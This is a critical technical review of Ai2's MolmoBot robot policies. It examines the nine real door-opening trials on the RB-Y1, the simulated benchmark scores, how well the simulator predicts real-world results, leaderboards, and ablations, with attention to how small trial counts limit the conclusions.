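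*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an article from around mid-2026, reports that some teams who volunteered as RoboArena evaluators often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. The organisers now mark policies that have had few trials. The article puts Spirit, a model by a Chinese start-up, and DreamZero near the top of the ranking. It doesn't mention MolmoBot, which may appear lower down. It also notes that π0.5 has held up well against newer models on such rankings, so Ai2 did not choose a weak model for comparison.

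## Door-opening tests on a real mobile robot

Ai2 has much less evidence that its policies work on a real RB-Y1, a two-armed robot on wheels, than on the Franka arm. Deshpande and colleagues report real-world success rates for the RB-Y1 on only one task, opening doors. In nine trials, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice.

### Why pulling is harder than pushing

All the doors in the test opened towards the robot. Deshpande and colleagues point out that a robot can open a push door by driving into it, even if its hand is in the wrong place. To pull a door open, it first needs a firm grip on the handle.

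A pull door also swings into the space where the robot stands. If the handle is 75 centimetres from the hinge, opening the door by 60 degrees brings the handle about 65 centimetres towards the robot and 38 centimetres to the side. The base has to back away while the arm follows this curve and the wrist turns with the door. Moving the base a few centimetres too far can pull the fingers off the handle or strain the arm. If the robot made the same error while reaching for a mug, it would have time to correct it before the gripper touched anything.

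### The specialist model

For this test, Ai2 used the Door Specialist, a version of MolmoBot trained only on opening doors. The later version of the paper lists 79,000 demonstrations of this task, totaling 429 hours, from 15,100 houses. The first version listed 99,300 demonstrations.

The policy receives camera images, joint angles, and a point in the image that marks the door. Ai2 left navigation out of the project, so the robot starts near the door.

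If the specialist ran for 100,000 training steps, as the multitask model for the RB-Y1 did, it trained on each recorded moment of door opening between six and seven times on average, five times as often as the multitask model.

### Nine trials on three doors

Ai2 tested the specialist on three doors, each in a different place. The doors had different surfaces and handles, and the walls and background clutter also differed. The robot tried each door three times, from a different position each time.

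| Door | Trial | Grasped the handle | Opened the door | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Hardware fault while grasping |
| 1 | 2 | No | No | Base collision |
| 1 | 3 | No | No | A joint reached its limit |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | No | Hardware fault while grasping |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Hardware fault while opening |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Hardware fault while opening |
| 3 | 1 | No | No | Base collision |
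| 3 | 2 | No | No | Hardware fault during the approach |
| 3 | 3 | No | No | Gripper turned the wrong way |

The hardware faults were emergency stops that the robot triggered itself. They occurred in five trials and ended three of them, because the gripper cannot be reset during a trial. The other two trials succeeded, and in both the stop came after the robot had grasped the handle. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the policy had already "committed to a successful trajectory". A simpler explanation is that the gripper stayed closed around the handle, so the robot only had to keep moving its arm and base.

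The policy may have caused some of these stops, even though they are called hardware faults. Robots often stop themselves when a joint meets too much resistance, and a policy can cause this by pulling against the hinge. But at least one stop must have had another cause, because it happened before the hand reached the handle.

The policy caused the other four failures. It drove the robot's base into something twice, moved a joint to its limit once and turned the gripper the wrong way once. All four happened before the robot gripped the handle, so whenever it did grip the handle in these trials, it pulled the door open unless there was a hardware fault.

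### Handles on the right

Doors 1 and 3 had their handles on the right, which was rare in the training data. The robot grasped the handle in only one of six trials on these doors, but in all three trials on door 2, whose type of handle was more common in the data. Deshpande and colleagues say this difference in the training data may explain the failures.

This is plausible, because a handle on the right means a hinge on the left, so the robot has to mirror the movement it practised most. The evidence is weak, however. If all three doors were equally difficult, door 2 would still get three of the four successful grasps by chance in about one of 21 such tests. A hardware fault caused one of the five missed grasps. Door 2 also differed from the others in its surface, walls and clutter, any of which could have made it easier.

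If the handles were the problem, it should be cheap to fix, because Ai2's program could generate more demonstrations with handles on the right.

### Two of nine against 77.7% in simulation

In simulation, the same specialist opened the door in 77.7% of 2,000 trials. On the real robot, it succeeded in two of nine trials (22%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 60%). That interval is too narrow for predicting success on a new door, because it is calculated as if the trials were independent, but both successes were on the same door.

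A policy with a true success rate of 77.7% would succeed in two or fewer of nine trials less than 0.1% of the time. Without the three trials that hardware faults ended, it would succeed in two or fewer of six about 2.5% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The simulated test may also have been easier. Ai2's door task includes both pushing and pulling, depending on where the robot starts, and Deshpande and colleagues give no separate simulated score for pull doors. If half the simulated doors were push doors and the robot opened all of them, its success rate on the pull doors would have been about 55%. At that rate, the robot would open two or fewer doors in six real trials about a quarter of the time, so such a result would be unremarkable. Separate scores for pushing and pulling would allow a fairer comparison.

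The timing also differed from the simulated test. Deshpande and colleagues say they ran the real robot with an "inference timestep" of 100 milliseconds for safety, and describe this as slower than in simulation. But they give 800 milliseconds for the simulated test, in which the robot carried out eight 100-millisecond movements between predictions. If both figures measure the time between predictions, the real robot made predictions eight times as often. Either way, the difference may have contributed to the policy's failures.

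### Simulated results for the other tasks

In the simulator, Ai2 also tested the RB-Y1 on picking up and placing objects and on opening furniture and appliances. Ai2 compared the multitask model, the Door Specialist and two versions of the much smaller MolmoBot-SPOC, one for loose objects and one for doors and furniture. A trial succeeded if the robot met the goal for five steps in a row (half a second) at any point.

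| Task | Trials | MolmoBot Multitask | Door Specialist | MolmoBot-SPOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 2,000 | 44.8% | not tested | 10.5% |
| Pick-and-place | 1,000 | 22.5% | not tested | 1.8% |
| Open a drawer, cabinet or appliance | 2,000 | 25.2% | not tested | 21.8% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 70.2% | 77.7% | 58.8% |

Door opening has the highest scores, even though the whole robot has to move. Doors are probably easier in other ways, since each is a single large object with its handle at a fairly predictable height, and some of the simulated doors may only have needed a push. Household objects vary much more in shape and position. Pick-and-place also had by far the fewest demonstrations, which may help explain why the multitask model scored lowest on it.

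The tests also used different scenes, with picking and placing in the Objaverse houses and door opening in the THOR houses. Deshpande and colleagues call the scenes for opening furniture "MSProcCrafted". No collection in MolmoSpaces has that name, but it probably refers to the hand-built rooms. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models on one task than for ranking the tasks by difficulty.

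The multitask model did better than MolmoBot-SPOC on all four tasks. It succeeded more than four times as often at picking and 12 times as often at pick-and-place, but its success rate at opening furniture was only 3.4 percentage points higher. For doors and furniture, both models receive a point marking the target. This may reduce the need to understand the instruction and recognise the object, which are the main strengths of a large pretrained model.

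One of the two explanations Deshpande and colleagues offer for the multitask model's lead is its "frozen VLM backbone", but Ai2 froze only the backbone's image encoder and connector. MolmoBot-SPOC also uses a frozen image encoder, so freezing alone can't explain the difference, though the larger pretrained model probably can.

Their other explanation is that training on several tasks together may have improved results on each of them. The door results don't support this, since the specialist beat the multitask model by 7.5 points, a difference too large to be chance with 2,000 trials each. But the specialist probably had about five times as much training on doors, so joint training could still have helped a little.

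### What counts as open

In the first version of the paper, a drawer, cabinet or appliance counted as open once the robot had moved it through 15% of its range. In the later version, the threshold is 67%, the same as for doors. A drawer with 40 centimetres of travel would therefore have to open about 27 centimetres instead of 6.

The multitask model's score is 25.2% in both versions. Applying the stricter threshold to the same trials would have turned every drawer that stopped between 15% and 67% into a failure, so the score could have stayed the same only if no drawer stopped in that range. That is unlikely among some 500 successes. More likely, Ai2 changed the description without repeating the test, and one of the two descriptions is wrong.

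The 25.2% could therefore mean that the robot opened a quarter of the drawers and cabinets wide enough to use, or that it opened many of them only a crack. The definition also applies to the demonstrations the policies learned from, so it is equally uncertain how far the furniture moved in those.

### Public claims about the mobile robot

Ai2 said in its announcement that it had tested the RB-Y1 on objects including drawers, cabinets, microwaves and doors, and that MolmoBot achieved zero-shot transfer on both robots. It gave no real-world success rate for the RB-Y1. It also described the furniture task as "opening and closing", although neither the training tasks nor the published tests include closing anything.

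Some news reports claimed more than the announcement did. The announcement lists "pulling or pushing doors through their full range of motion" among the task types, without indicating how often the robot succeeded. TechForge's *Ai2 building physical AI with virtual simulation data* (2026) reported that in physical tests the policies "successfully executed" tasks such as pulling doors through their full range. But the robot opened only one of the three real doors, and even in simulation a door counts as open at 67% of its range.

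The AI Economy wrote that MolmoBot "successfully handled" picking up objects, opening drawers and cabinets, and navigating doors on the two robots. The Decoder wrote that the model can open drawers and operate doors. Neither article gave a success rate for these tasks.

The RB-Y1 may well have opened real drawers. The paper has photographs of the real places where Ai2 tested it with loose objects and things that open, and Maya Guru, one of the four lead authors, was responsible for real-world tests on this robot. But without success rates, nobody outside the project can tell how often it succeeded.

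On the project's website, Deshpande and colleagues write that MolmoBot "can open doors zero-shot" on the mobile robot. This is true in that it opened one real door twice. But the page gives the 77.7% success rate from simulation and leaves out that only two of nine real trials succeeded, so a reader could easily think the robot opens most real doors.

The later version of the paper describes the mobile work more cautiously, replacing "effective" with "demonstrated extension". Two door openings can show that something is possible, but they are poor evidence that it is effective. The abstracts on the website and the paper's online listing still use the older wording, and the listing does so even for the November 2026 version.

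### No other model for this robot

Far fewer laboratories use the RB-Y1 than the DROID setup. Deshpande and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their policies are the first general ones available for the RB-Y1 that can pick and place objects or open things. They therefore had no existing model to compare theirs with, whereas on the Franka they had π0.5. Another group has trained a humanoid robot in simulation to open real doors, but comparing results from different robots and doors would reveal little about the policies.

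Ai2 could still have trained π0's architecture on its RB-Y1 demonstrations, as it did for the Franka with MolmoBot-Pi0. It could also have had a person steer the RB-Y1 through the same three doors to help find out what caused the emergency stops. The likely cause would have been the robot if the person had been stopped as often as the policy was, and the policy's movements if the person had opened every door without a stop.

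## Tests inside the simulator and how well they predict reality

In Ai2's main tabletop test, each policy had 120 real trials, and someone had to reset the scene after each one. In the simulator, a single task can have 1,000 or 2,000 trials, so chance affects the results much less. But simulated results are useful to someone with a real robot only if policies that do well in simulation also do well in reality. Ai2 has published evidence that they do, but it comes from policies that, unlike MolmoBot, were not trained in its simulator.

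### The eight tasks of MolmoSpaces-Bench

Kim and colleagues defined eight tasks, each with its own rule for success:

| Task | Robot | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate to an object | RB-Y1 | The robot stops within 1.5 m of the object, with the object in view |
| Pick | Franka | The object rises at least 1 cm |
| Pick-and-place | Franka | The receptacle supports at least half of the object's weight |
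| Place by colour | Franka | The same, with the receptacle of the named colour |
| Place next to an object | Franka | The gap is less than 5 cm |
| Open a drawer, cabinet or appliance | Franka | It is at least 15% open |
| Close a drawer, cabinet or appliance | Franka | It is at most 15% open, having started half open |
| Open a door | RB-Y1 | The door is at least 67% open |

The trials take place in scenes that Ai2 kept out of the training data. There are more than 20,000 of these scenes, containing over 22,000 objects that a robot can pick up, open or close. Ai2 balanced the trials across kinds of object and checked that a robot could complete each trial from its starting position.

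Kim and colleagues call the tests zero-shot because no policy trains on the benchmark. The simulator is entirely new to π0.5, but MolmoBot's tabletop policies learned from about 4,800 hours of demonstrations in it, so only the houses and objects are new to them.

The test for placing one object next to another has a stricter rule than Ai2 used for MolmoBot's demonstrations, which allowed a gap of up to 25 centimetres. A policy could imitate those demonstrations well and still fail the test. This may help explain why MolmoBot does worse on this task than on any other tabletop task.

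### How strong the correlation is

Kim and colleagues compared policies' simulated scores with their results on real robots. For picking, they used 752 trials from RoboArena, the network of laboratories that compares policies on real arms. They also used published results for CAP, a group of policies that each perform one skill, such as picking or opening.

A correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. The conference version by Kim and colleagues gives these values, with intervals in brackets:

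| Task | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.96 (0.92–0.98) | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) |
| Open | 0.85 (0.57–0.99) | 0.40 (0.20–1.00) |
| Close | 0.97 (0.62–1.00) | 1.00 (0.20–1.00) |

The abstract gives a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real results for picking. The evidence for opening and closing is much weaker because there were fewer real-world trials. For opening, the simulator ranked several policies in the wrong order.

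Even for picking, the correlation is based on only the eight policies in the chart's legend: CAP and three variants of it, π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and a model based on PaliGemma. Seven of these belong to two families, CAP and π0. The 752 trials make some of the real scores more precise, but they don't add any policies. If the eight are treated as a sample of all the policies one might test, a standard calculation gives an interval of 0.79 to 0.99 for the correlation. The published interval is narrower, presumably because it covers only the uncertainty in each policy's score.

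Physical Intelligence trained its π models mainly on real-robot data, and none of the eight had trained on MolmoBot-Data. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the simulator can rank policies that weren't trained in it, but it doesn't show that the simulator can rank them fairly against a policy that was.

A high correlation also doesn't mean the success rates match, because it would be just as high if every policy succeeded twice as often in reality as in simulation. The RoboArena scores include partial credit, so they aren't strictly success rates.

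The simulator is probably more reliable for testing one policy under different conditions. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5's success rate at picking fell from 28% to 2% when they blocked the wrist camera, but only to 20% when they blocked the external one. Changing the brightness made almost no difference. π0 was very sensitive to the wording of the instruction. It was 14 percentage points behind π0.5 when the wording was rare in the DROID dataset, but within one point of it when the wording was more common. Running all these tests on a real arm would take a laboratory weeks.

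### MolmoBot's tabletop scores

Deshpande and colleagues tested policies on seven simulated tabletop tasks, four of picking and three of placing. The flagship, MolmoBot (H=1), averaged a 64.1% success rate, and MolmoBot-Pi0 averaged 41.5%. π0.5 averaged 10.0% as released and 36.0% after 15,000 steps of fine-tuning on MolmoBot-Data. Three other VLAs (StereoVLA, LAP-VLA and X-VLA) averaged less than 5%. StereoVLA's average includes zeros for two tasks it could not attempt, because it needs a particular camera position and has learned to place objects only in receptacles.

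The main text of the MolmoBot paper reports 1,000 trials per task, but an appendix table lists 1,000 only for the easiest picking task and 200 for most others. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, far too small to explain a 54-point lead.

The first version of the paper gave π0.5 a simulated average of 31.3%, three times the later figure. That version may have reported real-robot results as simulated ones, which would explain part of the apparent drop. In the same passage, it gave MolmoBot-Pi0's average as 46.7%, which is that model's success rate on real robots, and the later version uses 31.3% in a sentence about real robots. But π0.5 also did worse on an individual task with randomly placed cameras, where the lower of its two versions' scores fell from 13% to 8% while the best of Ai2's policies stayed at 66%. Kim and colleagues had also measured about 28%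 for π0.5 in a picking test with 1,000 trials, compared with 18.1% in a similar test by Deshpande and colleagues. π0.5's simulated score evidently depends a good deal on the details of the test.

### Successes that don't last

For picking, Deshpande and colleagues report only oracle success (the goal is met at any moment), arguing that lifting an object has no natural end. For placing, they also report final success (the goal is still met at the last step). The gap between the two is how often a policy meets the goal and then undoes it.

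On the task of placing one object next to another, MolmoBot's best version reached 28.3% oracle success and 22.6% final success, so about a fifth of its successes didn't last. The fine-tuned π0.5 had the highest oracle success on this task but not the highest final success. Kim and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in the π models, which sometimes picked up an object and then lost it. In successful picking trials, π0 gripped and released objects 4.6 times on average before it met the goal, and π0.5 did so 2.7 times. Oracle success favours policies that keep trying but don't stop once they succeed, so final success is the better measure when the object needs to stay in place.

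*Atomic Policy* reports that MolmoBot scored 37.0% over 200 trials of the same task. That is about 9 points above Ai2's best oracle score, a difference that could just about be chance if Ai2 also ran 200 trials. An outside group has therefore roughly reproduced one of the simulated results and found no sign that Ai2 exaggerated it.

### Changing the renderer

MolmoBot could have learned to depend on how the classic renderer's images look, so Deshpande and colleagues ran some tests with Filament, a more realistic renderer. In the most varied of these, the external camera could be almost anywhere near the work area. Ai2's policies succeeded in 40% to 66% of trials, and the two versions of π0.5 in 8% to 30%.

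Policies that depended heavily on the classic renderer would have done much worse. But the mug still has the same simulated friction and the same kind of collision shape as the mugs in training, and a program built the house by the same rules. The test is therefore good evidence that MolmoBot can handle new visual conditions, but it doesn't measure whether the policy can handle different physics.

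### Comparing policies trained on simulated and real data

Deshpande and colleagues published simulated and real results side by side for cameras in a DROID-style position. The simulated test was picking, with 1,000 trials per policy, and the real one was the kitchen pick-and-place test, with 30.

| Policy | Robot data in training | Simulated picking | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot (flagship) | Simulated | 93.5% | 70.0% |
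| MolmoBot-Img | Simulated | 92.2% | 86.6% |
| MolmoBot (H=2), with two earlier moments | Simulated | 91.3% | 73.3% |
| MolmoBot-SPOC | Simulated | 70.4% | 36.6% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 66.2% | 53.3% |
| π0.5 | Real | 18.1% | 63.3% |
| π0 | Real | 13.5% | 20.0% |

All five of Ai2's policies did worse in the real kitchen than in the simulator, while both of Physical Intelligence's did better. In simulation, the small MolmoBot-SPOC succeeded almost four times as often as π0.5, a lead of 52 percentage points, but π0.5 succeeded more often in the kitchen. Thirty trials are too few to measure π0.5's lead there precisely, though enough to rule out a MolmoBot-SPOC lead anywhere near 52 points.

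The different time limits could explain part of this. Policies had 20 seconds for simulated picking and 60 seconds in the kitchen, and the extra time helps a policy that often needs several attempts. But the kitchen task was harder because the robot also had to put the object in the right bowl. That should have lowered π0.5's score, which instead more than tripled.

Across all seven policies, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.66. Among Ai2's five it is about 0.85, and the simulator also put π0 and π0.5 in the right order. These figures are rough, but they fit the explanation that the simulator ranks policies with similar training fairly well and gives a large advantage to those trained in it. DreamZero, which ranks near the top of RoboArena, also fits this explanation. It scored 44.3% in simulated picking, far ahead of π0.5 but 26 points behind MolmoBot-SPOC.

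MolmoAct 2, which learned from real-robot data, is another example. Ai2 reports a simulated average of 20.6% for it, less than a third of MolmoBot's, but it did far better than MolmoBot in the real kitchen test by Fang and colleagues.

Deshpande and colleagues try to make the comparison fairer with the fine-tuned π0.5, arguing that a policy trained on real data can reasonably be compared with theirs once it has had some training in the simulator. This helps, but the flagship trained there for 250,000 steps and π0.5 for only 15,000. Even that little training raised π0.5's simulator score from 10.0% to 36.0%. They give no real-world score for the fine-tuned version. If it did no better than the original on a real arm, the 26 extra points would reflect only familiarity with the simulator.

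The scores of 64.1% and 10.0% therefore don't establish that MolmoBot is six times as good as π0.5. The simulated tests do show that MolmoBot can handle houses and objects it has never seen, as long as the physics stays the same. They are also a reasonable way to choose between versions of MolmoBot, except when the versions score close together in simulation. The flagship and MolmoBot-Img were almost level in simulated picking but 17 points apart in the kitchen.

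### SIMPLER and LIBERO

Robotics researchers often use two older simulated benchmarks, SIMPLER and LIBERO. SIMPLER is meant to predict the real-world performance of policies trained on two particular real-robot datasets. LIBERO normally tests policies trained on its own demonstrations. Neither uses the DROID setup, so Deshpande and colleagues replaced the robots and cameras in both with DROID's. They then tested four policies without further training.

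On four tasks adapted from SIMPLER, MolmoBot-Img had an average success rate of 11.5%. It put the carrot on the plate in 45.8% of trials but never put the eggplant in the basket, stacked the cubes or put the spoon on the cloth. MolmoBot-Pi0, π0.5 and π0 failed every trial.

In LIBERO-Object, the robot has to find a grocery product such as ketchup or alphabet soup and put it in a basket. Deshpande and colleagues ran its ten tasks with the usual other products present, then without them:

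| Policy | With other products | Without other products |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot-Img | 8% | 36.6% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| π0.5 | 1% | 2.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 0.2% |

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks measure familiarity with particular objects and scenes more than general skill. They point out that the branded products look different from anything in MolmoBot-Data. Results ranged from 78% for chocolate pudding to 2% for butter, even with nothing else to choose from. In SIMPLER, no trials succeeded with the instruction "put spoon on towel", but some did with "put the spoon on the towel".

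π0.5's results support this explanation. It put the right object in the right bowl in 19 of 30 trials in a real kitchen, so a score of 0% or 1% can't be a fair measure of its ability to grasp and place things. Something about the adapted benchmarks must have prevented it from using that ability. MolmoBot-Img's score rose more than fourfold without the other products, which suggests that it often had trouble finding the right one.

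But the explanation doesn't excuse all the failures. MolmoBot-Img failed 98% of the time even when the butter was the only object to pick up, so there was no other product to confuse it with. Ai2 had also varied the wording of instructions in training so that small changes would not matter. Failing to find a spoon when the instruction leaves out "the" is therefore a real weakness, even if the benchmark's wording is odd.

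The explanation also weakens Ai2's comparison with π0.5. If unfamiliar objects and scenes can reduce a capable policy's score to almost zero in SIMPLER, they may do the same to π0.5's score in MolmoSpaces. Deshpande and colleagues answer that MolmoSpaces is far more varied, with over 94,000 environments and 11,000 objects, and that its scores have a "validated correlation with real-world performance". That variety prevents a few familiar objects from deciding the result, but all the environments share the same physics engine, and the correlation was measured on policies that had not trained in MolmoSpaces.

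Deshpande and colleagues add that MolmoBot kept its lead on both benchmarks, which is true of MolmoBot-Img. When the other products are excluded, the order of all four policies in LIBERO matches the real tabletop tests. The remaining results are too close to zero to rank the other three policies.

### The leaderboard

Ai2 keeps a public leaderboard for the simulated tests. According to Ai2's *evaluation guide*, it has separate MolmoSpaces and MolmoBot tasks. The combined MolmoSpaces score covers picking, pick-and-place, opening and closing, and the combined MolmoBot score covers seven picking and placing tasks. Developers can test their policies on the MolmoBot tasks on their own computers, using the commands in Ai2's *mb bench* instructions.

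On 20 June 2026, the leading entry was Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID, a policy by NVIDIA, as reported in *Cosmos 3* (2026). The same policy had topped RoboArena's ranking of real-robot results on 30 May. This is slight evidence that tests in the simulator can help identify a policy that also works well on real arms.

In May, TiPToP led the entries not trained on MolmoBot-Data. It plans its movements and uses pretrained models to interpret the scene. Kumar (2026) reports its score as 46.1% in *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search*, nearly double the next-best result in that group. Kumar's wording implies that at least one policy trained on MolmoBot-Data scored higher. Separating the two groups is sensible because a policy trained in the simulator has an advantage that may disappear on a real robot.

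*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares this leaderboard with RoboArena and with RoboLab, a simulated benchmark by NVIDIA, and finds no policy that clearly dominates all three. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. NVIDIA's staff run every RoboLab test, which makes cheating harder but limits how many policies they can include.

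## Which parts of the training data and design made a difference

To find out which parts of MolmoBot's training data and design mattered, Deshpande and colleagues ran ablations, retraining the model with one part changed at a time. They varied the number of demonstrations, object types and houses, and compared a few design choices.

### Small training sets for one task

Retraining the full model for every comparison would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers tested changes to the training data on MolmoBot-Img, the version that receives only current images. They trained it only to pick things up, using specially built training sets of up to 50,000 demonstrations, about 6% of the number of picking demonstrations in MolmoBot-Data. Training lasted 24,000 steps with batches of 512 recorded moments, also about 6% of the training that the released MolmoBot-Img received.

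The researchers tested each policy in the simulator and in 30 trials on a real Franka arm in a workroom. The real trials used six objects (a roll of tape, a mug, an aerosol can, a banana, a pill bottle and a wooden spoon), with five attempts at each. An evaluator counted an attempt as a success when the object was about 2 centimetres above the table.

| What changed | What stayed the same | In simulation | On the real arm |
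|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations: 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 | Houses and objects | Improved | Improved |
| Kinds of object: up to 100 | 50,000 demonstrations | Improved | Soon stopped improving |
| Number of houses | 50,000 demonstrations | Little change | Little change |

More demonstrations helped in both tests. All the policies had the same amount of training, so longer training can't explain the gain. A picking demonstration in MolmoBot-Data has about 73 recorded moments on average. If demonstrations in the special sets were about as long, training went through the smallest set about 17 times and the largest three or four times.

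The largest set used the same houses and objects but was also more varied, because Ai2's program chooses new camera positions, lighting, surfaces and friction for each demonstration. Five times as many demonstrations therefore contain five times as many combinations of these, so this ablation can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety in these settings.

The comparison of houses is cleaner because only the layouts and furniture became more varied as the number of houses grew. The total was fixed at 50,000 demonstrations, so the number of random camera positions and lighting arrangements stayed the same. The added variety made less difference than Deshpande and colleagues had expected. MolmoBot-Data exceeds other datasets most in its number of houses.

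Training on more kinds of object helped in the simulated test but not in the real one. The researchers suggest that the real test had too few objects, all of them common, to reveal a benefit. The simulated test used much more varied objects, from Objaverse. To add unfamiliar objects to the real test, they replaced the tape and the spoon with an apple and a screwdriver, kinds of object absent from every training set. But these two accounted for only 10 of the 30 trials. If more variety in training had raised the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, the policy would have gained about two successes, too few to distinguish from chance.

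### The claim that variety closes the gap

In its announcement, Ai2 presented MolmoBot as a test of its hypothesis that dramatically increasing the variety of simulated environments, objects and camera conditions could close the sim-to-real gap. Krishna called this a "bet" in a statement printed by AI News (2026). On the robotics podcast Automated, Krishna described a similar bet from 2023, when the team was working on navigation. The Decoder attributed to Krishna the claim that the gap shrinks when variety increases, without calling it a bet.

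The ablations give this idea little support on the real arm. More houses made little difference, more kinds of object helped only up to a point, and no ablation tested camera variety separately. The first version of the paper concludes that the amount of data matters more for picking than the variety of environments. That is a reasonable reading of the house result if "amount" includes the new camera positions and lighting in each demonstration.

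Deshpande and colleagues give three reasons why more houses may have helped so little. One is that each house has many rooms, so even a few houses can contain varied surroundings. If so, the smallest number of houses in the ablation was already enough. Ai2 could check this by training a policy in a single room.

Another probable reason is the frozen image encoder, which was pretrained on real photographs and may let a policy cope with a new kitchen without training on thousands of simulated ones. This is awkward for Ai2's hypothesis, because real images would then provide part of the ability to handle new settings that was supposed to come from simulated variety.

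The MolmoBot paper also points out that picking is a simple task. It takes less than five seconds and involves only an object and its immediate surroundings, so the rest of the room hardly matters. Houses could matter more to a robot that has to drive around furniture to reach a door. But all the data ablations were on picking with a fixed arm, so they don't show whether houses matter for the RB-Y1 or for other fixed-arm tasks, such as putting a mug in a bowl.

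Another limitation is that the special sets were tiny compared with the full dataset. At a larger scale, extra houses might start to help once more demonstrations in the same houses stop improving a policy. At the scale Ai2 tested, though, a lab that wanted a better picking policy would have done well to record more demonstrations in its existing houses before building new ones.

### Cameras and physics

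The most important ablation that Ai2 has not published is a comparison of MolmoBot with a policy trained on fixed cameras. On the project's website, Deshpande and colleagues attribute MolmoBot's tolerance of odd viewpoints to its randomised training cameras. Their videos show the policy still working when somebody moves the camera or changes the height of the table during a trial. The videos are good evidence of the tolerance, but without that comparison they don't show its cause. The kitchen test with a DROID-style camera doesn't show the cause either, because the objects and the room changed along with the camera.

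Ai2 could run this ablation with recordings it already has, because each Franka demonstration includes images from both a nearly fixed shoulder camera and free cameras. It could train one policy on each set of images, then test both on a real arm with the camera in several positions. If the policy trained on free-camera images did much better from unfamiliar positions, that would directly support Krishna's bet, at least for cameras.

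It is also unknown whether physics randomisation, which varied friction, mass and joint damping, helped MolmoBot. Tests in the same simulator can't fully answer this, because they don't include the ways real contact differs from simulated contact. A full answer would require training one policy with varied physics and one with fixed physics, then testing both on a real arm.

Ai2 estimates a cost of one to two cents per episode, so 50,000 new demonstrations with fixed physics would cost $500 to $1,000. Training a policy on them with the same setup as the other ablations would take about a twentieth as many training examples as the flagship needed. The real trials would probably cost the most.

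Several other design choices also lack a published comparison, including the deliberate errors in the scripts' movements and the extra weight on retried grasps. The first version of the paper lists image augmentation (the random changes to colour and sharpness) among the things it studies but gives no result for it.

### Absolute or relative joint positions

The clearest design result is that predicting absolute joint positions worked much better on the real arm than predicting changes from the current position. Deshpande and colleagues trained one version of MolmoBot-Img each way, both for 200,000 steps on the full mix of tabletop tasks. The two versions did about equally well in simulation. The first version of the paper reports that the gap on the real arm appeared across three sets of tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

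A possible cause is that real joints don't always reach the commanded position. Suppose a joint should move from 30 degrees to 32 and then to 34, but friction stops it at 31.5. An absolute policy still commands 34 in the next step, while a relative policy commands another 2 degrees, which takes the joint to 33.5 at best. These small shortfalls can add up until the policy detects and corrects the error. In the simulator, the arm responds just as it did in the demonstrations, so the relative version doesn't have this disadvantage.

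Ai2 had some warning of this from earlier findings from PolaRiS, a system for testing policies in simulated copies of real scenes, so it trained MolmoBot-Pi0 on absolute positions from the start. But a developer who relied on MolmoSpaces alone would have had no reason to prefer either version and might well have released the worse one.

The result may also apply to the RB-Y1, for which Ai2 trained only relative policies. Relative positions could partly explain why the Door Specialist did so much worse on real doors than on simulated ones, since a two-armed robot on wheels has many more joints that can fall short of their target positions. This is only a guess without an absolute policy for the same robot, but it would be worth testing before attributing the gap to the simulated doors.

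### Eight noise levels or four

Deshpande and colleagues also compared flow-matching training with one, two, four and eight noise levels for each recorded moment. The success rate in simulation rose steadily up to eight levels, but on the real arm it was highest with four.

The real-world result is weak evidence against Ai2's choice of eight for the released models. If all four policies had the same true success rate of 70%, the best and worst would still differ by about 17 percentage points on average in 30 trials each. The simulated trend is more believable because it rises at every step, but the comparison of joint positions shows that it may not carry over to a real arm.

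### Earlier images or longer training

The flagship differs from MolmoBot-Img both in its earlier images and in its 50,000 extra training steps. To separate the two, the researchers gave MolmoBot-Img the same extra training without the earlier images. The success rates below match the workroom in the main tabletop test, where each policy had 30 trials:

| Policy | Training steps | Success rate | Successes |
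|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot-Img | 200,000 | 76.7% | 23 of 30 |
| MolmoBot-Img, trained longer | 250,000 | 83.3% | 25 of 30 |
| MolmoBot (flagship) | 250,000 | 90.0% | 27 of 30 |

Taken at face value, longer training accounts for half of the gain and the earlier images for the other half. But each half is only two successes. Even the whole gain of four successes, or 13.3 points, could be chance. The usual approximation for the standard error of the difference is:

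standard error = √(0.767 × 0.233 / 30 + 0.900 × 0.100 / 30) ≈ 0.095

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

difference = 13.3 ± 1.96 × 9.5 ≈ 13 ± 19 points

So the flagship could be anywhere from about 5 points worse than MolmoBot-Img in the workroom to 32 points better. The result is fragile because two of the four extra successes came from a single task, putting the timer in the box, which the flagship completed three times out of three and MolmoBot-Img only once.

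The results from the other rooms don't make the benefit of earlier images much clearer. Over all 120 trials, the flagship led MolmoBot-Img by 6.7 points, but it did worse than MolmoBot-Img in the kitchen, and the version with two earlier moments did worse than the flagship overall. In simulation, MolmoBot-Img averaged 61.6%, the version with two earlier moments 62.4% and the flagship 64.1%. The flagship's 2.5-point lead over MolmoBot-Img is probably real, given the large number of simulated trials, but the extra training alone could explain it.

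### What 30 trials can distinguish

When two policies each succeed in about half of 30 trials, a gap of less than about 25 percentage points, or eight successes, could easily be chance. A true difference has to be about 35 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Trials on the same object also tend to have similar results, so 30 trials on six objects provide less information than the 30 independent trials these calculations are based on.

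The real-arm results on houses can't rule out a gain of 10 or even 20 points, but the simulated test also found little change, so a large benefit for picking is unlikely. For kinds of object, the simulated test did find a benefit, so the real-arm test may just have been too small to show a clear trend. The result on demonstrations has the best support, because it appeared in both tests. But on the real arm alone, three equally good policies would come out in that order about one time in six.

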